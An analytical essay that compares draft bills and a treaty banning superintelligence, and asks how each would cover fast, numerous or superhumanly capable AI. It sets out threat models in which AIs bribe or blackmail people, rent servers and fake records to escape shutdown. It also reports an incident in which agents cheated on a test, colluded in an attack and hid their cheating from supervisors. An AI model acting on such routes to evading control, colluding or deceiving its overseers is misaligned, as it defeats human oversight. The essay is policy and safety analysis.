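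The figure of several hundred million comes from estimates that Karnofsky adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that each copy uses 10^14 FLOP per second. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

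But a training run of 10^30 FLOP is about 250,000 times the size of DeepSeek-R1's. Today's models are capable enough that developers seem likely to reach human level with much less computation, in which case they will start with far fewer chips. The training cluster in the earlier example could run about 500,000 copies. Running 300 million copies would take 600 such clusters, or about nine doublings of software efficiency, and Case C would have to grow 3,000-fold. So the argument depends heavily on rapid growth, which people would have some time to notice.

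Karnofsky assumes that the copies would coordinate against people and leaves why they might do so to later posts. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence that they could, although those agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to seize power.

Karnofsky defends the last premise against the objection that people own the servers and can switch them off. He expects hostile AIs to behave well until they control some property where they are safe, because they would lose an earlier fight. They might bribe or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or break into a company's systems and fake the records of what its servers are doing. He thinks limiting the number of copies would not remove the danger, because a single escaped copy could rent spare chips and multiply. A balance of power between companies or countries would not help either if all their AIs sided with one another.

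This is plausible in a world that has already handed much of its economy and military equipment to AI. It is less plausible before then, because AIs without bodies would depend on people to run power stations and repair machines. The danger therefore depends on both how many copies people run and how much they delegate to them.

### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a more capable population, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that combines all three forms of superintelligence. The AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and runs as millions of copies that can work separately or together. Its quality may still fall short of Case Q, because an AI could be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner without reasoning in ways that no expert could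 match.

Amodei asks what a national security adviser should make of a new country of 50 million such geniuses, who think ten times as fast as people in other countries. The country might be hostile, or it might obey orders, in which case terrorists could use its citizens as mercenaries or a dictator could use the whole country to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it might cause mass unemployment or change the world too quickly for anyone to adapt. Amodei thinks the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

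The phrase combines the three forms, so it helps to remove them one at a time to see which makes the country dangerous. A single genius thinking ten times as fast as a person would probably not alarm the adviser much. Fifty million ordinary professionals at that speed would, because they could do the work of 500 million people. Numbers therefore seem to account for much of the danger, but this workforce has 5,000 times the throughput of Case C.

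Misuse is a better reason to worry about Case C at its actual size. A dictator needs police, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse an order or leak it. A hundred thousand agents that always obeyed could replace many of the officials, even if the agents had no goals of their own and never escaped human control.

Amodei favours limited rules now and stronger ones if evidence of concrete danger appears, but does not conclude that governments should ban such systems. He sees a real risk that powerful AI will seek power, but rejects the claim that it inevitably will, because theories about how models will behave have often been wrong.

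### The view that quality is the decisive danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are mainly concerned with how capable an AI is, not how many copies of it exist. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that people would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a supplement to the book, they define superintelligence as AI so capable that no individual or real group of people could compete with it in any practically important domain.

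On this view, quality matters because it removes defences that might work against human-level agents. People can understand a human-level agent's plans, ask equally skilled people or AIs to look for weaknesses, and learn from the incidents they survive. They couldn't rely on any of these defences against Case Q, whose plans might depend on ideas that would never occur to a defender.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, similarly treats misuse, war and economic disruption as possible catastrophes that humanity would probably survive, while a misaligned superintelligence could do irreversible harm. It acknowledges that human-level AI "poses significant risks" but focuses mainly on superintelligence. Its halt on systems that could automate AI research is therefore largely meant to prevent superintelligence.

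Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Karnofsky mainly about how likely billions of human-level AIs are to defeat humanity, and how likely one superintelligence is to do so. Either victory would be equally irreversible. Yudkowsky and Soares also call superintelligence "plausibly overkill", and the AIs in their book's takeover scenario start out only slightly smarter than people.

Some campaigners' reasons for a ban also apply to systems they don't propose to ban. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, wants to ban AI that is vastly more capable than people in every domain. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, he points out that a nuclear weapon can't improve itself, replicate or resist being shut down. But a human-level agent with access to its own weights could replicate, and it could resist shutdown by the ordinary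 methods Karnofsky describes. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, likewise describes AI that is vastly more capable than people and able to overpower national security institutions. A large enough group of human-level agents might be able to overpower those institutions without being vastly more capable than people.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in the magazine Reason, raises a different objection. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, which makes any sufficiently intelligent system an agent by definition. But understanding and acting are separate abilities, and nothing in the description of Case Q gives it goals. Apart from this definition, Yudkowsky and Soares also expect powerful AIs to pursue goals stubbornly because doing so helps with many kinds of task. Whether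 developers can get the ability without the goals is therefore a practical question.

### Services instead of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that a large collection of specialised services, which he called Comprehensive AI Services, could provide everything people want from superintelligence.

A translation service might know more chemistry, history and psychology than any person, but its task ends when it has translated the text. Acquiring more computers or avoiding shutdown would not help it finish, so developers who trained it for efficiency would tend to remove such behaviour. Some services would design new ones, so AI research could speed up without any one system improving itself.

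Drexler also argued that operators could prevent these systems from conspiring. A conspiracy is easier when its members are few and similar, deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can succeed even if some refuse to join. Operators can make it harder by using many systems with different training, information and roles, including some assigned to find fault with the rest, and by starting each task with a fresh copy that remembers nothing.

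Case S could satisfy much of this if each copy did short, separate jobs, although the copies would all have the same weights. Case C would satisfy little of it, because its agents are similar and work together on one long project. Having 100,000 agents is also less of a safeguard if a minority of them is enough to carry out an attack, as 700 agents were in the attack on Hugging Face. On Drexler's view, Case Q could be safe if it answered one limited question at a time and a variety of rival systems checked its answers.

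However, AI did not develop as a set of separate specialists. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, notes that Drexler's report did not discuss foundation models, which a developer trains once and then adapts to many tasks. A translation service and a programming service may now run on the same weights and share the same flaws. A commenter on the post thought that AI was moving towards one huge system that acts as a unit. Drexler disagreed in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, writing that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well. Part of the model does still fit, since a chatbot that answers one question has a limited task. But checks between services are weaker if the services are copies of one model.

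Drexler never claimed that services would always be safe. They could help criminals, or build a dangerous agent if asked. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, which is a problem for any law that would permit one and ban the other.

### Firms, states and copies

The economist Robin Hanson had a different reason to expect large numbers of systems to be safe. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, his 2019 response to Drexler on Overcoming Bias, compared the fear that a few powerful AIs will take over the world with older fears about a few giant firms. He argued that innovation rarely comes in the very large lumps that would let one AI suddenly pull far ahead of the rest. If progress comes in small steps from many developers, their systems can keep one another in check.

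Hanson also expected to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. The Hugging Face incident may be such a sign, since it was a serious failure that people survived and can learn from. But he thought AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks badly wrong, and faster progress leaves less time to respond to each warning.

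People already live with organisations that are more capable than any individual. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* says that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense, because they fall short of Bostrom's collective form. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence already exists in markets, democracies, corporations and religious communities (Columbia's Data Science Institute, *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social*). He argued in a talk that imagining superintelligence as an autonomous machine leads engineers to build AI in worse ways (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence*, 2025).

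If Case C is only another large organisation, governments could tax it, inspect it and break it up instead of banning it. But states are also large organisations, and some have killed millions of people. Rivals often stopped these states, which also depended on people who could refuse orders, resign or defect. These limits might not apply to copies of an AI.

A country needs about two decades to raise and educate a worker, but an operator with spare chips can start another copy of a human-level system in minutes. Copies also communicate faster than people, so a plan could spread through the whole group before a person had read the first message.

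Shared weights matter more, because they make the members' decisions less independent. Suppose each of 100,000 employees independently has a 1% chance of joining a conspiracy. About 1,000 will join, and there is almost no chance that even 1,200 will. If 100,000 copies each have the same 1% chance but always make the same decision, there is a 99% chance that none joins and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is 1,000 in both cases, but only the copies have a realistic chance of all turning against their operator at once.

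Real copies fall between these extremes because they face different circumstances. In the Hugging Face incident, more than half of the agents that found the message board joined the attack. Similarity also has advantages, since testing one copy reveals a lot about the others and a developer who finds a flaw can correct it in all of them. These differences justify stricter rules for a large group of identical agents than for a company, but they don't show that every human-level system is too dangerous to use.

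### The cost of a broad ban

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which appears to cover human-level systems. OpenAI released Astra the same day, and the company's president said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

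The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responded with *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower families' costs. He thinks a ban would give up much of this to prevent mostly speculative dangers, and would prefer to continue safety research and testing alongside development.

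A ban on Case Q alone would give up discoveries that require better-than-human thinking, possibly including cures for some diseases. Extending the ban to human-level systems would also give up cheap programming, legal advice and medical diagnosis as good as skilled people provide. MIRI acknowledges that even its draft, which leaves existing AI in use, would forgo beneficial capabilities.

Castro's objection is therefore strongest against that extension. Supporters of the extension have to show that the danger human-level systems would pose even with Case Q banned outweighs the extra benefits lost, not just that advanced AI in general is dangerous. That is hard to show for Case S, where fast copies might serve thousands of separate customers, but easier for Case C, because few businesses need 100,000 agents working on one project.

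ITIF also argues that an American ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the risk, because China would keep developing advanced AI. MIRI's draft partly supports this. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is one reason it proposes a treaty. The objection applies to any ban by a single country, whichever forms of superintelligence the ban covers.

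Several of these writers do not propose a ban, but their arguments still have implications for the three cases:

| Argument | Case S | Case C | Case Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Prohibit, since the copies could multiply and join forces | Prohibit | Prohibit |
| Amodei | Limited rules for now | Limited rules for now | Limited rules for now |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Prohibit as a route to Case Q | Prohibit as a route to Case Q | Prohibit |
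| Browne and Miotti | Unclear whether speed alone is enough | Prohibit only if the group is vastly more capable than people | Prohibit |
| Drexler | Permit for limited tasks | Permit if the agents are diverse and check one another | Permit for limited tasks with independent checks |
| Hanson | Permit | Permit | Permit if rivals are close behind |
| ITIF | Permit | Permit | Permit |

A ban could also treat Case C separately, by limiting how many copies of a model an operator may combine on one project while leaving the model available to separate customers. This would keep most of the benefits Castro describes and make it harder for anyone to assemble an obedient workforce of 100,000. It would not stop agents from organising themselves into a group, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

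## What the wording of current bills and draft treaties covers

Some bills and draft treaties define superintelligence by comparing a system's abilities with people's, and others define it by the harm the system could do. None of the definitions below mentions speed or the number of copies, so whether they cover Cases S, C and Q depends on how a court or regulator interprets their more general wording.

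None of the four main texts is law. Sanders and Casar published a summary of their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced the bill on 23 September. The bill would prohibit anyone in the United States from developing or deploying superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already defined superintelligence in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, but so that the government could study it, not ban it.

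The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would make it a crime in Britain to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence. Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the bill to Parliament in September 2026, and his version may differ in places from ControlAI's draft. The government has refused to back the bill, so it is unlikely to pass.

| Definition | Case S | Case C | Case Q |
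|---|---|---|---|
| US summary, first test: matches or exceeds people in a broad range of tasks | Covered, even with one copy | Covered, even with one agent | Covered |
| US bill as reported, first test: exceeds people in most tasks | Only if speed counts as performance | Only if the agents count as one system | Covered if the tasks are hard enough |
| US bill as reported, second test: could destroy or disempower humanity | Doubtful unless the copies join forces | Doubtful at this size | Probably covered |
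| British draft: could defeat the state's authorities and seriously damage security | Possibly covered | Probably covered if the agents count as one system | Probably covered |
| MIRI's draft treaty: superhuman enough to destroy humanity | Doubtful | Doubtful at this size | Probably covered |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, for study only: human-level, autonomous and potentially able to modify itself | Depends on the copies' autonomy | Probably covered | Depends on its autonomy |

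### "Match" and "exceed"

Under the 3 September summary, a system is a superintelligence if it "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A human-level system matches a skilled person by definition, so a single copy from Case S or Case C would be illegal at any speed. The summary does not specify which humans the system has to match. If the standard is an average adult, many models on sale in 2026 could qualify, because they do better than most adults at programming, translation and law exams.

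The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's summary closely follows Hawley and Blumenthal's, but leaves out two of its three requirements. Both require a system to match people, though Hawley and Blumenthal's covers "most domains or tasks" and the summary's covers "a broad range", which could be fewer than half. Hawley and Blumenthal also require that the system be able to work autonomously for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives, and that it have the potential to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A service that matched people at most tasks but stopped at the end of each short job would therefore fall outside their definition.

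A loose definition does less harm in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, because developers would not face prison for building a system that meets it. Developers of the largest models would have to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The programme would help Congress judge whether such systems could become superintelligent, and draw up options for preventing or managing that, including nationalisation. If the definition covers too much, the main drawback is some unnecessary study.

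The bill of 23 September seems to be narrower than the summary, which covered systems that "match or exceed" human ability. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, describes the first test as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also report that the system has to exceed human ability. The change is likely but not certain, because all three are paraphrases and a reporter could easily shorten "match or exceed" to "exceed". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's Senate office, still called the legislation "forthcoming" on 3 September, so the sponsors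 had time to change the wording.

If the bill does require a system to exceed people, a copy that only equals a skilled person no longer meets the first test. Cases S and C contain only such copies, so they meet it only if speed or the number of copies counts as "performance".

Whether Case S exceeds human performance depends on whether the test is timed. A copy that gives the same answer as a skilled person in a fiftieth of the time only matches that person on an untimed test, but exceeds them on almost every task if speed counts. A timed test would also cover far more than Case S. Leading models already write several times faster than people read, so they would "exceed" people at nearly every task the models can do competently. To separate Case S from an ordinary chatbot, the law would have to specify how much faster than a person is too fast.

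Case C raises a different difficulty, because the agents could be compared with one person or with a large organisation. A hundred thousand agents can do more than one person on any project that divides into parts, but so can five people. Compared with an organisation of 100,000 skilled people, the agents exceed human performance only if they coordinate better or work longer hours. The reported wording doesn't settle which comparison is right.

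The word "most" makes the test unreliable even for one copy. Suppose a regulator lists 100 tasks, and a human-level system is equally likely to score slightly above or slightly below a skilled person on each. If the tasks are independent, the system has about a 46% chance of beating people on more than half of them. Two equally capable models could therefore be classified differently, and a developer could change a model's classification by arguing about which tasks belong on the list. A system far better than any person at 40 tasks, including hacking and persuasion, would be lawful under this test if it was worse than people at the other 60.

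Even Case Q might not meet the test. Quality superintelligence, as Bostrom described it, can do intellectual work that people can't, but it may be no better than people at the work they can do. For example, if a person already adds up an invoice correctly, the system can't do it more accurately. If most of the listed tasks were of this kind, Case Q would only match people on them, and the test would not cover the system it was most clearly written for.

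### Whether adding copies modifies a system

The summary covers systems that reach the threshold and those that "can easily be modified" to reach it. The obvious purpose is to stop developers from selling a model with a disabled ability that customers could quickly restore. If the phrase is also in the bill, it may affect Case C, because someone who lawfully runs one human-level copy can start many more. It is unclear whether starting more copies counts as modifying the system.

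In ordinary English, copying an AI system probably doesn't modify it, just as buying a second car doesn't modify the first. Hawley and Blumenthal define an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", and copying a program leaves the original unchanged. Someone who reads the Sanders and Casar bill the same way would conclude that only changes to the weights or the code count as modifications.

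The case for the other reading rests on the difference between a model and a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues propose that a system includes the components around the model. If a court accepted that, connecting another thousand copies through a shared message board would change the system. Moving a model to faster hardware would also change the system, so this reading would help with Case S too.

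A court would then have to decide whether the change was easy. Starting a copy takes minutes, but 100,000 copies would occupy a fifth of the training cluster in the earlier example. Running that many is easy for the company that owns the cluster but impossible for most of its customers. Getting the copies to outperform people is harder, because many of the experiments with large teams found small gains from adding agents. If better coordination software became widely available, the same change would become easy even if the model stayed the same.

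The main problem with counting copying as a modification is that it would ban even a single copy of any human-level model that someone could easily multiply into a superhuman group. Changing "match or exceed" to "exceed" would then make very little difference for human-level systems. If copying doesn't count, the first test covers Case C only when somebody has already assembled the agents and a court treats them as one system. Sponsors who want to allow one copy and ban a coordinated population would do better to write that rule directly than to rely on "easily be modified".

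### The ability to disempower humanity

The American bill has a second test, and it bans any system that meets either one. In the summary, the second test covers AI systems that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The news reports of 23 September describe the test as the ability to destroy or disempower humanity.

"Undermining" is the vaguest word in the summary. A successful disinformation campaign undermines a government without disempowering humanity. Read as a whole, the sentence seems to require that the undermining be a means of disempowering humanity, which is a much stricter test. But a prosecutor could argue that Congress chose the American government as an example so that prosecutors would not have to prove anything about the rest of the world.

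This test doesn't depend on how a system thinks, so it could apply to all three forms. Case Q is the most likely to meet it, because defenders might not understand its plans. Case C is doubtful, because Karnofsky's argument that human-level AIs could defeat humanity involves thousands of times as many copies. In Case S, the copies don't work together, and one fast professional probably can't overthrow a government. The reported wording leaves open whether the test should count what the copies could do together.

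It would also be very hard to prove that a system could disempower humanity, because nobody can safely test this and experts disagree about it. ABC News reports that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and the September summary includes a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A jury would have to decide beyond reasonable doubt that a catastrophe that hadn't happened could have. Nuclear safeguards avoid this difficulty because international inspectors keep account of a country's plutonium rather than judging whether it could destroy a city. They treat 8 kilograms as roughly the amount from which a country might make a bomb.

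Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a provision in his bill with Sanders that would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify the system's own functions. An inspector can test for most of these abilities quickly.

If the ban works as Casar described it, it might cover everything that the word "exceed" left out. A human-level system with a chemist's knowledge can help somebody design a chemical weapon unless its developer has removed the knowledge or reliably blocked its use. Deception is even more common. Axios reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize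 today's AI* (2026) that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, by its sponsors' own account.

The precursor rule may be milder than that. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign in the bill's section-by-section summary, and a regulator can respond to a warning sign without banning the system. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. Most human-level systems could stay lawful if the characteristics are grounds for closer inspection. But if any one of them makes a system illegal, Cases S and C are probably illegal too, and neither definition of superintelligence makes much difference to their status.

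### The British bill

ControlAI defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not compare the system's thinking with that of humans.

These verbs describe different achievements. Neutralising the army would take an extraordinary system, but even ordinary burglars can circumvent the police. The requirement of serious damage to national security excludes ordinary crime, but it may not exclude a group of human-level hackers that could disable several ministries for a month. The draft is also unclear about whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. One is probably enough, since the list only defines "relevant human authorities".

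For this reason, the British test covers Case C more easily than a test about the fate of humanity does. A hundred thousand skilled agents would outnumber the staff of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, by more than ten to one. One fast copy from Case S is a less obvious threat. The system in Case Q probably qualifies if it can find weaknesses no defender would think of.

#### Developing, deploying and operating

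Both ControlAI's British draft and the American summary make developing and deploying crimes, but only the British draft adds operating. This addition matters most for the forms of superintelligence that need no new model. Suppose a company licenses human-level weights that someone else trained lawfully, and runs 100,000 copies on its own servers as a single team. The company is certainly operating the team, but it has arguably not developed anything. It may not have deployed anything either, because Hawley and Blumenthal define deploying as giving people outside the developer access to the system, and Sanders and Casar's bill might use the word in the same sense.

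The offences require different mental elements, which still leaves a gap. A person commits the development offence by acting intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk, but the deployment and operating offences require intention. A company that kept adding agents without checking what they could do together might say that it never intended to operate a superintelligence. The prosecution could reply that the company only had to intend to operate the system, whatever it believed about the system's abilities, or that combining the agents was itself reckless development. Either side might succeed. Individuals who face up to life in prison have a strong claim to a clear rule, and adding recklessness to the operating offence would remove the doubt.

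#### Precursor skills

In addition to defining superintelligence, ControlAI's draft lists four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. A system has one of these skills only if it can use it without meaningful human direction. Doing something designed to materially improve such a skill counts as facilitating superintelligence, which is part of the development offence.

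The law also covers accidental improvements. If someone's work materially improves a precursor skill, the law presumes that the work carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping to develop it. The court then considers whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have gone ahead. Because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too, anyone who trained a stronger general model might face this test. The provision could therefore restrain progress towards Case Q long before a model came close to meeting the main definition.

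It may also apply to Case C. The draft defines a precursor skill as a capability of an AI system, and doesn't require improvements to come from training. If 100 agents can break into a bank and 10 can't, adding the other 90 improves the system's hacking, provided that the group is a system. The same is true of giving the same agents a better way to divide the work.

If a precursor skill in a running system reached or approached a dangerous level, the interior minister could order the operator to restrict the system's use for up to six months, even if nobody had broken the law. The minister could also renew the order. This seems to be the draft's most useful power against speed and collective superintelligence, because it applies whether the danger came from new weights or from more chips.

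#### Automated AI research

The draft also makes automated AI research a crime, with the same maximum penalties as developing superintelligence. The ban covers work in which AI systems "acting with material autonomy" do a substantial part of the research, such as choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, producing training data or designing AI chips. A speed or collective superintelligence could produce a quality superintelligence by doing this work.

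Under the draft, a system has material autonomy when it determines or strongly influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved these before each major stage. A laboratory could therefore stay within the law by having an employee approve each stage. Waiting for approval would considerably slow copies of the system running at 50 times human speed, unless they had other projects to work on in the meantime.

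How much protection this gives depends on the quality of the approval. The draft's explanation of what it means for a system to exercise a precursor skill independently disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". The research provision has no such wording, so an employee who approved 200 proposals in a morning without understanding them might satisfy it. Adding that phrase would help, though a court would still have to decide how well a person needs to understand a proposal that 100,000 agents spent a week preparing.

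### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty appears on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under Article I, countries would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means", and to prevent anyone within their jurisdiction from developing it. Article II defines superintelligence as any AI with "sufficiently superhuman cognitive performance" to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

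This is a higher bar than either bill sets. A system that could overthrow one government, or even permanently rule over people without killing them, might not meet it. The system also has to be superhuman as well as dangerous. A large enough group of human-level agents could qualify if "cognitive performance" refers to the whole group, but not if it refers to each agent separately. The broader reading has some support, since the treaty defines AI as a "computational system" that performs tasks requiring cognition or planning, and a network of agents fits that description.

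Under MIRI's draft treaty, anyone who develops AI in breach of the technical limits and without authorisation from the treaty's international agency is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. An inspector then has to prove only the breach, not what the finished system could have destroyed. In practice, the limits would probably matter more than the definition of superintelligence.

The draft treaty covers training well but copying less well. It defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, and its list of research methods relevant to frontier models excludes techniques that leave the parameters unchanged, such as better prompts. An operator who starts 100,000 copies of a permitted model changes no parameters, so it would be hard to argue that this is "AI development" in breach of a training limit. The words "by any means" in the treaty's main promise might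 still cover the result, but the inspector would then have to show that the group of copies could destroy humanity.

The treaty's members can add to its category of "dangerous AI activities", meaning those that substantially increase the risk of somebody creating a superintelligence. Members could add the operation of very large coordinated groups of AI copies, but they would first need to notice the danger and agree on it, which might take longer than starting the copies.

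### A system with several owners

Almost all of these texts refer to "a system" or "an AI", though the events that prompted them did not always involve just one. Sanders's announcement of the American bill cited the Hugging Face attack, which Axios reports involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents. A ban on a superintelligent system might not apply to a thousand agents that are superintelligent only as a group.

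Britain and the United States each have a general statute under which singular words in other statutes include the plural unless the context suggests otherwise. A ban on "a superintelligent system" therefore applies to someone who builds three of them. But it doesn't follow that the ban covers several lesser systems whose combined abilities amount to superintelligence. Similarly, a person who owns two 30-kilogram dogs does not break a ban on owning a dog that weighs over 50 kilograms.

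In *Niz-Chavez v. Garland* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that "a notice to appear" meant a single document, despite the general rule that singular words include the plural. Immigration law required the government to send a person this notice with certain information in it, and the Court ruled that spreading the information over two documents did not meet the requirement. The case had nothing to do with AI, and the purpose of a ban on superintelligence might lead a court to decide differently. But it shows that a defendant could seriously argue that a ban on "a" system does not cover a group of systems, especially in a criminal trial, where courts tend to resolve doubts in the defendant's favour.

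If one company runs the agents, a court could reasonably treat the agents, the software that connects them and the servers as a single system with a single operator. ControlAI's definition would allow this, because it covers any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. Treating the agents as one system is much harder when they have different owners. Suppose 1,000 companies each run 100 human-level agents, and the agents hire one another through an open market. There are as many agents as in Case C, but each company controls only 0.1% of them.

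Even if a court accepted that the market was one superintelligent system, it might find nobody to convict. No company developed the market, and none intended to operate more than its own 100 agents. ControlAI's draft makes a person liable for helping to bring about someone else's offence, but in this case nobody else may have committed one. The draft also applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain, and the market could be spread across 30 countries. If a company ran the marketplace, it would be the most promising defendant.

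ControlAI's draft seems to recognise that a superintelligence could be made of many parts. It would require the government to report each year on international risks, including the "emergence, aggregation or coalescence" of abilities that might bring a precursor skill to a dangerous level. This requirement would oblige a minister to look for such a system but would not make one illegal.

Hawley and Blumenthal's definition depends less on superintelligence being a single system. It describes superintelligence as "artificial intelligence" with certain traits, and defines artificial intelligence as a technology rather than a particular program, so it could more easily cover a network. But the duty to take part in testing applies to the developers of individual models, so nobody would be responsible for submitting the network as a whole. The advantage of MIRI's treaty is that it makes governments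 responsible for preventing superintelligence. A government could violate the treaty by allowing a dangerous network to form, even if no single company was to blame. Governments would still need domestic laws setting out what companies must do.

Financial law offers a model for such a rule. An American investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's shares has to disclose it. If several investors agree to act together, the law treats them as one person and adds up their holdings, so they can't avoid the rule by buying 4% each. A ban on superintelligence could likewise count agents with different owners together when they pursue a common project.

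The comparison with investors is limited. Investors who act together usually know it, and they leave emails and contracts behind. The owners of agents in a market may have no common purpose, and the agents may develop one without their owners' knowledge. A rule for agents would probably have to depend on how much the agents influence one another rather than on what their owners agreed. It would also have to require owners to check for that influence, since companies would otherwise be safer not checking.

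### The same weights on both sides of the line

Definitions by harm have advantages. They follow the reason for the ban, so they exclude systems that are highly capable but harmless. They don't require anyone to decide whether speed, numbers or quality produced the danger, and they can cover kinds of AI that nobody has built. Neither ControlAI nor MIRI defines AI by its trained weights, so conventional software written by agents could also count.

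The harm a model can do depends on how people run it. Suppose that crippling the computer systems of a country's police takes 500,000 hours of skilled work, and that the attackers have 30 days before the defenders repair the weaknesses. A copy running at human speed can work 720 hours in that time, so the attack needs about 700 copies. Under a definition like ControlAI's, an operator running 800 copies would have a superintelligence, while one running 600 copies with the same weights would not.

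At 50 times human speed, 14 copies would be enough. Poor coordination would raise the number. With a *λ* of 0.7, the value that some forecasters use for researchers, 700 copies' worth of work would take about 11,000 copies. All of these numbers are invented, and nobody would know even roughly where the real threshold was. An operator could cross it when demand was high and fall back below it a few days later. ControlAI's draft addresses such temporary crossings by treating each day of a continuing offence as a separate offence, but the operator would still need a way to know on which days it was breaking the law.

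One response is to judge a model by what its weights could do on all the hardware that somebody might obtain, regardless of how many copies are actually running. The word "can" in ControlAI's definition, or "could" in MIRI's, would support this. It gives developers a single answer for each model, but that answer would change as the world's supply of chips grew. A model that was lawful in one year might become a superintelligence two years later even if nobody had changed or run it, and nearly every human-level model would eventually be covered. The alternative is to judge each group of copies as it runs, which leaves a developer free to publish weights that become dangerous only when someone else runs them.

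The threshold also depends on a country's defences. A country that repairs its police computers raises the number of copies an attacker needs, and one that connects its power stations to the internet lowers it. The same system could therefore count as a superintelligence in Britain but not in Norway. If the police ran their own AI agents, the threshold would rise with the number and speed of those agents, so a government could make an illegal system legal by buying more chips for itself. Buying the chips would be a sensible way to reduce the danger, but it is odd for a criminal law to depend on such a purchase.

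Punishment is awkward for similar reasons. Sanders and Casar's summary would have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Under ControlAI's draft, a court that convicted someone would have to order the forfeiture of the relevant model weights, hardware and copies, and then their destruction unless investigators needed them. Destruction makes sense in Case Q, because the danger comes from the weights. In Case C, the weights might belong to a product that thousands of other customers use lawfully. Splitting up the agents would end the danger, but the court would still have to order the destruction of at least the operator's copies of the weights, and it is unclear whether the order could extend to everyone else's.

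## What limits on training leave permitted

A limit on training computation avoids most of these problems, because an inspector can count operations without judging what the finished system could do. But it applies only to training, so it mainly restricts quality. It doesn't restrict how fast the model later runs or how many copies run at once.

Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so a cap on training compute limits both the model's size and how much it can learn from. A common rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 90 billion weights on 1.8 trillion tokens of text, and 10^25 FLOP allows about three times as many of each.

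If somebody then runs the smaller model as the 100,000 agents of Case C, at 10 tokens a second each, the agents will use as much computation in about nine weeks as training the model did. A training limit covers the 10^24 FLOP used in training, but not the 10^24 FLOP used in those nine weeks or the roughly fifty times as much that would follow if the agents ran for ten years.

### Comparing the thresholds

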